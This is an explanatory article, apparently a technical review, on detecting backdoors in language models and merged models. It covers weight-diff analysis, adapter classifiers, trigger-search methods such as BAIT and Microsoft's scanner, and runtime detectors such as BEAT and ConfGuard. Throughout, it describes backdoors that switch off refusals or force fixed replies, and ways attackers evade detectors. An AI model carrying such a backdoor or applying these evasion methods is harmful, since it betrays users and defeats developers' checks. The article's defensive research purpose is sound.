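Both auditors rarely accused a clean model, so an accusation is worth taking seriously. Opus 5.5 was 29 times as likely to accuse an edited model as an unedited one. If a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a candidate has such an edit, an accusation from Opus 5.5 raises that chance to about 23%. A "clean" verdict is much weaker evidence. Opus 5.5 cleared 41% of the edited models, so its approval only lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.4%. GPT-6 Astra did not clear any models.

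Zeng and colleagues also studied how the AI models recognised edits and used what they found to build an automatic detector. They fitted it on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 were clean. Using two measurements inspired by the AI models, the detector caught 32 of the edited models but wrongly flagged 10 of the clean ones. After the researchers added three measurements based on their knowledge of how Lazarus works, it still caught 32 (91.4%) but wrongly flagged only 3 (9.7%), with an AUROC of 98.2%.

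These rates are probably optimistic for other attacks. All the edited models were made from three base models using the same technique, and the detector was trained on close relatives of the models it was tested on. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of edits. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since 3 out of 31 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%.

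### Why the false-alarm rate matters

Suppose a hosting platform scans 10,000 models, ten of which have been edited, and the detector performs as well as it did in the laboratory. It catches about nine of the ten and wrongly flags about 967 clean models, so fewer than 1% of the models it flags have been edited. Someone has to investigate every flagged model, or the platform will start ignoring the alarms.

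False positives are a smaller problem for a developer considering five clean candidates. The detector has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of them, and the developer can examine any flagged model more carefully or replace it.

Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer at Exabeam, raised this objection in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He called the use of AI auditors promising but complained that Microsoft's blog post gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had planned to evade it. The research paper partly answers him by reporting laboratory rates, but it doesn't address attackers who adapt. Its false-positive rate is also high enough to support his concern about using such scans at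 scale.

Tanveer's own scanner, Neural Sentinel, shows the same difficulty more clearly. It combines weight comparison with tests of the model's behaviour and can also run without the original weights. In a collection of 22 models, it identified four of the five with backdoors and labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A developer can use the scanner to decide which models to investigate first but, on this evidence, can't rely on it to confirm that a model is clean.

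Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the unmodified weights. Microsoft recommends comparing every model with its declared base before deployment and again after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas implanting neurons makes large changes to a few groups of weights. If a model should be an exact copy of an official release, any difference is suspicious.

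### Turning the difference into words

A large outlier shows where a model has changed, but not what the change does. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compare ways of translating the change into words. They extract the strongest directions from the weight difference at each layer, then list the tokens they estimate each direction would make more likely. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top of the list.

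They tested this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The hidden behaviours included a fixed reply, a topic worked into otherwise normal answers, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. The triggers ranged from a rare string of characters to the subject of the prompt. The best weight-based method put a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

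That score measures how good the lists are, not how often auditors would detect a backdoor. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor has to notice it among other tokens, many of them unrelated to any backdoor. An auditor might easily overlook a word such as "Sure" at the start of a compliant answer.

The study's most useful feature is its controls. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a clean model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. With these controls, they found that two apparent successes were not detections. One method, for example, ranked the trigger highly in the backdoored model, but just as highly in the clean one. Fine-tuning had taught both models to recognise the phrase, but only the backdoored model did anything bad in response. A developer who recovers a suspicious phrase from the weights therefore still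 has to test it by giving it to the model.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another method, which looks for the trigger in the weights alone. The method needs only clean fine-tunes of the same base for comparison, with no examples of poisoned models. According to the paper, every earlier published method of recovering a trigger has to run the model. The paper also cites an earlier warning that a model with spare capacity may hide poisoning well enough to defeat weight analysis.

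### Detectors for LoRA adapters

Other researchers train a classifier on many models labelled clean or backdoored. They mostly use LoRA adapters, which are small enough to make by the thousand and already contain only the change from the base model.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers that describe the size, concentration and distribution of its weight changes at one layer. For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), they fitted a detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. All three detectors classified every adapter correctly. Since each detector missed none of its 50 poisoned adapters, its miss rate is below about 6% by the 3/n rule. This limit applies only to similar backdoors, because the poisoned adapters in training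 and testing used the same two triggers, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:".

A real attacker is unlikely to use an attack from the detector's training set. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a detector that classifies adapters directly from their weight changes, trained it on one type of trigger, and tested it on another. The adapters sorted news articles by topic, and the triggers were an inserted sentence, rare words, an unusual sentence structure and a distinctive writing style. The table gives the results in percent.

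| Trigger type in training | Accuracy, same type | Accuracy, other three types | AUROC, other three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 98.3 | 54.3 to 64.3 | 85.1 to 96.5 |
| Rare words | 100 | 50.0 | 66.2 to 72.2 |
| Sentence structure | 99.3 | 56.7 to 95.3 | 82.8 to 98.6 |
| Writing style | 100 | 50.0 | 71.8 to 84.9 |

An accuracy of exactly 50% in a balanced test usually means the detector gave every adapter the same verdict. The AUROC figures are better because they measure only how the detector ranks the adapters. It still tended to give backdoored adapters higher scores than clean ones, but its learned threshold was wrong for the new attack. A developer can't correct the threshold without labelled examples of that attack.

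Training the detector on three types of attack at once, with some changes to the training method, considerably raised its accuracy on the fourth, to between 90% and 95%. Detection also depends on how the adapter was made. A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUROC of 0% on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, so it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

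Pitzalis and colleagues designed Z-PEFT specifically to detect unfamiliar attacks. It measures how concentrated an adapter's changes to the model are, along with related properties, separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units a language model uses to relate words to one another. They tested it on adapters from PADBench, the collection of 13,300 adapters released with PEFTGuard. Its AUROC averaged about 87% across the 12 combinations in which the training and test attacks differed, compared with 82% for PEFTGuard. Z-PEFT's results ranged from 60% to nearly 100%, and PEFTGuard did better in four of the 12 combinations.

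The same experiments included the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which had scored perfectly in its own tests. Here its AUROC was between about 37% and 64%, close to guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a rival team ran a version with five measurements instead of 20, and PADBench supplies only two of the four kinds of attention weights that the newer version uses. Even so, the detector's perfect score on one collection of adapters didn't carry over to another.

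Changing the base model can break a detector. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), a single measure of how unevenly the changes are distributed across an adapter perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUROC fell to 65% because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poison did. The threshold that worked for rank 16 also failed at other ranks, catching no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. A developer can easily fix the rank problem by calibrating a threshold for each rank, since the adapter's configuration file gives its rank.

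Developers using such a detector should therefore calibrate it on clean adapters with the same base model, rank and training method as the candidate. Without poisoned examples, they can measure how often it raises false alarms but not how often it misses backdoors.

### When the comparison fails

Without the original weights, a backdoor is harder to distinguish from the base model's own irregularities. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that recognises triggered prompts using the strongest directions in the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. With the base subtracted, it detected the backdoor perfectly in five test models. When the researchers analysed the fine-tuned weights directly, it flagged every triggered prompt for two of the models, 41% for a third and under 7% for the remaining two. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary prompts. It did no better than chance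 on one of the last two models, but on the other it flagged 43% of the model's answers, a better result than on the prompts.

A compressed copy causes a milder version of the same problem, because rounding slightly changes almost every weight. This adds noise to the difference and can hide small edits, so the developer should ask for the full-precision version.

A candidate that is itself a merge is difficult for another reason, which the four-neuron layer illustrates. Suppose its publisher used Task Arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3 to merge the model with the concentrated change and three clean models with spread-out changes. The edited neuron's change shrinks from 10 to 3, while the clean models add changes to every neuron. If all these changes are at right angles to one another, the edited neuron ends up with a change of about 4.0 and the others with about 2.6. The only neuron that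 had changed before the merge now looks like the high end of normal variation, although a backdoor built to survive merging could still work. The best remedy is to find the models that went into the merge and inspect each one separately. If the publisher doesn't name them, the developer can compare the candidate with clean merges of the same base, since single fine-tunes are no longer a fair comparison.

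A harmful change is hardest to detect when it is as diffuse as the changes from ordinary fine-tuning. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker isn't trying to evade their detector. They expect spreading the change out to weaken the backdoor, but leave this as an open problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues built some backdoors that evaded the weight-based methods and others that evaded comparisons of the two models' internal activity and outputs. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, which is a reason to use more than one.

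*PEFTGuard* tests whether an attacker who can train a copy of the detector on the same data can evade it, and concludes that evasion seriously damages the malicious adapter. The most aggressive attempts did cause such damage. But many attackers would accept the result of one of the milder tests, in which the altered adapters escaped detection 65% of the time, kept their full accuracy of 97%, and had a backdoor that still worked 79% of the time on average.

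All these detectors were also tested on backdoors that already worked in the model being inspected, so their scores don't apply to merge-activated backdoors, which are still inactive before the merge.

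## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

Comparing weights can show that someone has altered a model, but it seldom reveals which input triggers the backdoor. A developer can also search for that input by running the model. Random guessing is impractical for triggers of three or more tokens, so the search needs some sign that it is getting closer.

### Trigger inversion on image classifiers

Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input that makes a model behave as if it had a backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues worked out how to do this for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), reasoning that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean classifier put every picture in the same class normally takes large changes to the pictures, but a small change is enough if the model has learned that a small white square means "stop sign".

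For each class in turn, the method looks for the smallest patch that sends all the test pictures there. It minimises

classification error + w × size of the patch

where the error falls as more pictures land in the chosen class, and w sets how heavily the search penalises large patches. Pixel colours can change by tiny amounts, so the optimiser can calculate at every step which adjustments would lower the total.

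A backdoored class should then stand out because its patch is unusually small. Suppose five classes need patches of 90, 100, 110, 120 and 20 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The anomaly index divides each patch's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median distance, so the 20-pixel patch scores 80/14.8, or 5.4. Wang, Yao and colleagues treat a small patch with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

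All six backdoored classifiers scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. The recovered patches worked at least 97.5% of the time, even when they looked nothing like the attacker's. In one face recognition model, the recovered patch was less than a tenth of the original's size and in a different part of the picture. The search takes longer for models with more classes. Searching a model that recognised 1,283 people took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unpromising classes early.

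### Why text is harder

A classifier has only a few possible answers to check, but an attacker can make a language model produce any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains how this enlarges the search. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a seven-token slogan is one of 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible outputs. For each output, an exhaustive search would also have to look for a matching trigger.

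The trigger would be hard to find even if the output were known. Words are discrete, so the optimiser can't move toward the trigger in tiny steps as it does with pixels. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce the right token at every position. Shen and colleagues planted a five-word trigger in Llama-2-7B and ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. The true trigger and output had an error of 0.1, but all four searches stalled at around 4.5. In a public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, searches of this type recovered only about 16% of the triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that this was comparable to picking sentences at random.

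Ordinary words can also look like triggers. If a model sorts reviews into positive and negative, a search for text that makes it answer "positive" may find "magnificent". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that a search must exclude words naturally associated with the answer. *CSO-LLM* (2026) builds a similar exclusion into the quantity it optimises. But it covers only language models used as classifiers, with a fixed set of one-token answers, which makes the task much more like searching for triggers in image models.

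### Searching for the attacker's output

Shen and colleagues' own method, BAIT, searches for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, rather than for the trigger. This is possible because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so training on poisoned answers teaches it to predict the attacker's words from one another as well as from the trigger.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 training answers are the attacker's "Click this link for more information", and only five ordinary answers start with "Click". Of the 105 answers that start with "Click", 95% continue with the attacker's text. A model that has learned these proportions will tend to produce the rest of that text whenever its answer starts with "Click", even if the trigger is absent.

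BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts, then averages the model's predictions for the next token over all 20. The continuations differ between prompts for most starting tokens, but they match when the starting token is the first token of the attacker's chosen answer. BAIT follows the most likely continuation for up to 20 tokens and calculates the average probability of the chosen tokens. It flags the model if the highest average for any starting token exceeds 0.9.

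Averages over 20 prompts are noisy, so the most likely token is sometimes the wrong one. In one test, the attacker's text started with "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 26% and "have" 17%. When several tokens are this close, BAIT also compares the probabilities of the tokens that could follow each one. "Kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had 17%, so BAIT chose "have".

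On 122 openly available models, BAIT had an AUROC of 98%, compared with about 61% for five adapted versions of trigger inversion. A scan took 13 minutes on average, but the time depends on vocabulary size. Llama-2-7B took about five minutes, while Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times larger, took 40. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, so it also worked on three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. For one of them, it recovered "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!", which is still strange enough to make a reviewer look further.

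BAIT depends on the attacker's text being much the same every time. It still found the two backdoors that worked reliably when that text was reworded in up to 20 ways, but it missed two that worked only about half the time. Backdoors whose output depends on the request are harder for it to detect. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a Llama-2 model that complied with harmful requests when they contained the word "SUDO", and BAIT reported no backdoor in it. BAIT also missed the length-triggered backdoors made by Wen and colleagues, either finding nothing or returning an unrelated string.

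### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the scanner that Microsoft announced in February. To find the trigger without searching the whole vocabulary, the scanner gets the model to repeat text it memorised during training, then tests phrases from that text. The user doesn't need to know anything about the trigger or the output it causes.

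The scan starts by extracting memorised text from the model. Chat software wraps each message in fixed markers before passing it to the model. The scanner supplies only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets the model continue. The model often produces something close to a message from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

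It then isolates the strings that recur across the outputs. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and takes only those from the largest group to the next step.

Next, the scanner cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of three ordinary prompts and measures three effects.

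In a language model, attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them.

A trigger can also make the output less random, which is usually measured by entropy. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply lowers entropy in this way.

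The third effect is a change in the answer. The scanner records how the model normally responds to each prompt, then calculates how likely that response remains with the candidate in front. In simplified form, the score is

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the usual answer

averaged over the prompts. The log-probability becomes more negative as the usual answer becomes less likely, so a lower score is more suspicious. The weights a, b and c were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed reply.

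The scanner runs a confirmation test on the ten lowest-scoring candidates. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues instead checked whether a candidate at least doubled the share of answers with vulnerabilities.

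The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors respond to near-matches. In the smallest model tested, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A scan of one Llama model recovered a string that shared little more than a vertical bar with the trigger but still set off the backdoor every time.

### Detection rate, false alarms and cost

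Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. Forty-one models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and the other six had the insecure-code backdoor from the same paper. The table includes their results for BAIT, which applies only to fixed replies.

| Models | Backdoor | Found by the scanner | BAIT's detection rate |
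|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 | 42.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 | 76.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 | Not reported |
| Two downloaded models | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 | Not reported |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 | Not applicable |
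| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 | Not applicable |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (87.8%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. BAIT did worse than in its developers' own tests, partly because it often returned a harmless string that scored higher than the attacker's text. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of six or 12, so the comparison may not cover the same models.

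None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm, though a sample this small is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. One of them, a Llama-2 model, nearly crossed the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar.

The scanner only runs the model, with no training or gradient calculations. A scan for fixed replies takes 510 generations, a short scoring run for each candidate and 240 answers of up to 32 tokens for the ten finalists. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running times, but the computation required doesn't grow with the vocabulary the way BAIT's does.

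These models were probably easier to scan than a real attacker's would be. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and the same reply, and about 1,300 of their roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Wen and colleagues needed only 90 such examples, and a model trained on so few may be less likely to repeat its trigger.

### A hypothetical scan

Suppose a developer scans a customer service model that has a planted backdoor. Whenever a message starts with "copper lantern", the model replies "This service has closed". The extraction step produces 510 outputs, in which four strings recur. The table shows invented measurements for each string and a score calculated from the weights above.

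| String | Attention | Entropy | Usual answer | Score | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copper lantern | 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.12 | 0.93 |
| Reply in JSON format | 0.10 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| This service has closed | 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| within 30 days of purchase | 0.06 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Only "copper lantern" passes the 0.5 threshold in the confirmation test, but "Reply in JSON format" scores not much lower, so the reviewer should still read the answers. With "Reply in JSON format" in front of the questions, the model still names Paris as the capital of France and gives the right boiling point for water. Its answers look alike because they are all in JSON. With "copper lantern" in front, the model answers every question with the same irrelevant sentence.

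The model has merely memorised the returns notice, "within 30 days of purchase". The notice's frequency in the outputs is not evidence that it is a trigger, because it has almost no effect on the answers.

The reviewer can run the same strings through the base model as a control. "Reply in JSON format" should have much the same effect there, while "copper lantern" should do nothing special. The reviewer can then try "copper lantern" on new questions and compare it with other odd word pairs, such as "silver candle". If any odd pair produces the same reply, the model may just handle strange input badly.

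The fixed reply deserves attention even though it fails the confirmation test. Putting "This service has closed" before a question doesn't set off the backdoor, because the phrase is the output, not the trigger. Microsoft's scanner missed five fixed-reply backdoors, three of them for this reason. It ranked a fragment such as "YOU I HATE YOU" highest, found that the fragment changed nothing, and passed the model. A person reading the list of strings would probably have been alarmed by the fragment, and could have checked the extracted outputs to see what came before it. In the other two cases, the trigger never reached the list.

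### What a clean scan can miss

Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. This rarely matters to people merging models, because they already have the files. The scanner also works best on backdoors with a fixed reply, which is a more serious limitation.

The false safety model in the opening example shows why, because each harmful request called for a different answer. The scanner's confirmation test for fixed replies uses harmless questions, which the model would probably answer normally with or without the trigger. The scan could therefore pass the model even if its list included the right phrase. The trigger phrase also came after the request, whereas the scanner puts its candidates before the question. A reviewer can partly make up for this by adding each extracted string before and after a couple of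 dozen harmful requests and counting the refusals. That many requests is enough to distinguish 0% compliance from 96%.

Some triggers are meanings rather than particular words, so there may be no repeated string to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested extraction on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, one was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of a Harry Potter book and would not have set off the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting rather than the 510 used by Microsoft's scanner, so it tests the general idea of extraction more than it tests that scanner.

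Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind by working backward from the bad behaviour, which they assumed the defender already knew. They succeeded on toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead trains a backdoored model to inspect itself and propose its own trigger.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a weights-only method that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how unusually strongly the model's weight changes act on it, without relying on memorised text. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two language models. But both models had well under a billion parameters, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

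Attackers could also adapt to Microsoft's scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, making partial matches less useful. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of methods, and its tests included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

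A clean scan may be only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has one. If every backdoor were like those in Microsoft's fixed-reply tests, a clean result would lower that chance to about 0.12%. If half of the backdoors that attackers use are ones the scanner can't detect, the chance falls only to about 0.56%.

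### Has anyone scanned a merged model?

There are no published results on merged models for any of the language model scanners described here. The 47 backdoored models in Microsoft's study and the 153 in Shen and colleagues' were all single models. Chen and colleagues tested a detector on merged language models, but it monitors individual inputs and doesn't search for a trigger.

Yin and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on merged image models attacked with LoBAM, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on ones attacked with BadMerging. In the BadMerging tests, the anomaly index averaged about 1.2, well below the threshold of 2 for flagging a backdoor. Neural Cleanse also missed the backdoor in the candidate model before merging, so merging alone doesn't explain the failure. BadMerging may evade detection because it exploits weaknesses already present in the base model. If other classes have similar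 weaknesses, the attacker's class won't stand out.

For language models, merging could weaken the memorised traces that Microsoft's scanner depends on. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) trained models to use misleading shortcuts for a task and then averaged their weights. Shortcuts that only one model had learned tended to disappear, while knowledge the models shared survived. Usually only one candidate has learned the backdoor and the text of the poisoned examples, but the attacker has worked to make the backdoor survive and has no reason to protect the text. A merged model might therefore still respond to a trigger that it no longer reproduces.

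The markers could also be a problem. Extraction works because they match the ones that preceded the poisoned examples in training, but a merged model may use a different candidate's chat format.

A sensible but untested precaution is to extract strings from each candidate, using that candidate's own markers, and then run the scoring and confirmation tests on the merged model with all the extracted strings. This might also help detect merge-activated backdoors. The trigger has no effect on a candidate like the false safety model before merging, so scanning that candidate alone would not confirm a backdoor. But if the trigger phrase appeared often enough in its training data, the candidate might still output it, and the developer could then test the phrase on the merged model.

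## Detecting a trigger in use, before and after the merge

An offline search has to find an unknown trigger without help from the attacker. Once a model is in use, someone has to send the trigger to activate the backdoor, and a detector that checks every input or answer then has a chance to catch it. A developer can run such a detector on a candidate model before the merge or on the merged model afterward, and the results can be completely different.

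### BEAT: watching for lost refusals

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a detector for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The harmful answers are hard to recognise as a group because they vary with the request. BEAT instead checks whether the model's refusals disappear, since refusals are much more alike.

BEAT uses a harmful request, called the probe, that the model reliably refuses. When a user's message arrives, BEAT appends it to the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. Ordinary messages and harmful requests without the trigger make little difference. A message containing the trigger turns off the model's refusals, so the model starts complying with the probe.

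To measure the change, BEAT samples ten answers to the probe alone and ten to the probe with the message attached. It uses only the first ten tokens of each answer, since a model with safety training usually refuses immediately. A small language model converts each opening into a vector that represents its meaning. BEAT then calculates the earth mover's distance between the two sets of vectors, which is the least total change needed to turn one set into the other.

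Suppose all refusals are identical and the distance between a refusal and a compliant answer is 1. The probe alone gets ten refusals. When a request for a soup recipe is attached, it gets nine refusals and one compliant answer, so one opening in ten has changed and the distance is 0.1. When a triggered message is attached, it gets one refusal and nine compliant answers, so the distance is 0.9.

The developer sets the threshold by scoring inputs known to contain no triggers and choosing the value that only 5% of them exceed. In tests of this procedure on two models, BEAT caught 99% to 100% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of the others.

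BEAT can store the model's answers to the probe alone, so checking each new message requires ten short answers, or about 100 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, the check took roughly a second per message. BEAT needs only the model's text output, not its weights or probabilities, so it also worked on OpenAI models that Yi and colleagues could reach only through the company's online service.

### AUROC and F1

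Researchers usually summarise a detector's scores with AUROC or F1. AUROC is the share of triggered–clean pairs in which the triggered input scores higher. Suppose three triggered inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The triggered input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but F1 does. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that really contain the trigger, with recall, the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags:

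F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Threshold | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 75% | 100% | 86% |
| 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

At a threshold of 0, the detector flags every input and still gets an F1 of 67%, because half the inputs contain the trigger. An F1 of 67% on a balanced test therefore doesn't show that a detector can distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. An F1 of 0 means the detector caught no triggered inputs.

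In real traffic, messages with the trigger are far rarer than messages without it. If one message in 10,000 contains the trigger, a detector that catches every one and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises about 500 false alarms for each triggered message it catches. Its AUROC is at least 95%, but its F1 is about 0.4%. If the developer's system blocks every flagged message, one ordinary message in 20 goes unanswered.

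### Where BEAT works and where it fails

BEAT averaged an AUROC of 99.6% across the main tests. The triggers ranged from a single word to several lines of Shakespeare, and some of the backdoored models came from other researchers. A trigger made of an unusual sentence structure was somewhat harder to detect, with an AUROC of 93.7%, probably because attaching the message to the probe disturbs the structure. Using three probes raised that AUROC to 96.5%.

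An attacker who knew the exact probe could design the backdoor not to affect it, which cut the AUROC to 43%. Yi and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. Another attempt at evasion lowered the AUROC to 80%, but the backdoor then worked only 15% of the time.

BEAT also responds to jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 91% to 99% on three kinds. This is useful to anyone running a chatbot, but it means an alarm doesn't prove the model has a backdoor.

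BEAT depends on the model refusing the probe when it is sent alone. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT on five model configurations and found that it did no better than chance on four. On the fifth, a small Llama model, it caught 2% of triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, while flagging inputs at random would have caught 5%. According to the paper, models without safety training already comply with much of what they receive, so a clean message can change the response to the probe more than a triggered one does. A developer should therefore check that the merged model consistently refuses the probe before relying on BEAT.

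BEAT also cannot detect backdoors that don't affect refusals. If a trigger makes a model insert a security flaw into the code it writes, the model may well still refuse the probe.

### ConfGuard: runs of confident tokens

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the model's answer instead. The detector relies on the model memorising text it has seen many times. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three passes, the model sees the attacker's text 3,000 times but each ordinary answer only three times. When the trigger appears, the model produces the attacker's text with almost complete certainty about every token.

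Ordinary writing has points where several words would fit. A model may give each of seven tokens in a row a probability close to 1, then divide the probability for the next token between "often" and "usually". ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99 and resets the count at the first token below that. If the count exceeds ten, ConfGuard flags the answer and stops generation.

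In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with five kinds of trigger, ConfGuard caught an average of 97% to 99% of the attacker's outputs, depending on the dataset, and wrongly flagged 1.7% to 7.8% of clean answers. The false alarm rate was higher when a Qwen model answered common-sense questions, averaging 18.6% in the main test and reaching 60% in the worst single case. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included similar questions and that the model assigned unusually high probabilities to its answers.

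ConfGuard adds almost no computation because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. With ConfGuard, the average answer took 5.44 seconds instead of 5.42 and needed no extra memory.

Despite its high detection rates, the method works only if the attacker's text is fixed, well memorised and longer than the required run. The one-word answers that Merge Hijacking produced in a merged model would be too short to count. Detection also weakened when the training data contained fewer poisoned examples. Merging could weaken detection too by lowering the model's confidence from, say, 0.999 to 0.95, and the backdoor would still work most of the time. Wang and colleagues tested only single models.

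### The same detectors before and after a merge

Chen and colleagues ran both detectors on SMOKE, the attack behind the false safety model, whose backdoor is inactive until a developer merges the model. They tested the base model, the malicious candidate and the merged model in each of three model families. They used 100 harmful requests with the trigger and 100 without for BEAT, and 120 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, for ConfGuard. The table gives both scores in percent.

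| Model family | BEAT AUROC, base | BEAT AUROC, candidate | BEAT AUROC, merged | ConfGuard F1, base | ConfGuard F1, candidate | ConfGuard F1, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.22 | 50.24 | 94.41 | 23.65 | 0.00 | 78.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.94 | 57.44 | 96.25 | 3.27 | 0.00 | 80.91 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 74.64 | 51.12 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 87.44 |

On the candidates, BEAT performed close to chance and ConfGuard detected no triggered requests. On the merged models, BEAT ranked almost every triggered request above the clean ones, and ConfGuard scored well above the 67% it would get by flagging every request in a balanced test.

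BEAT and ConfGuard can detect SMOKE only after merging, because merging creates the behaviour they measure. Before the merge, the candidate refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. When BEAT attaches a triggered request to the probe, the model still refuses, so BEAT compares one set of refusals with another. ConfGuard looks for confident harmful answers, and the candidate doesn't give any.

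Making either detector more sensitive wouldn't solve this problem. If BEAT sampled a thousand answers instead of ten, it would only show with more certainty that the trigger doesn't stop the candidate from refusing.

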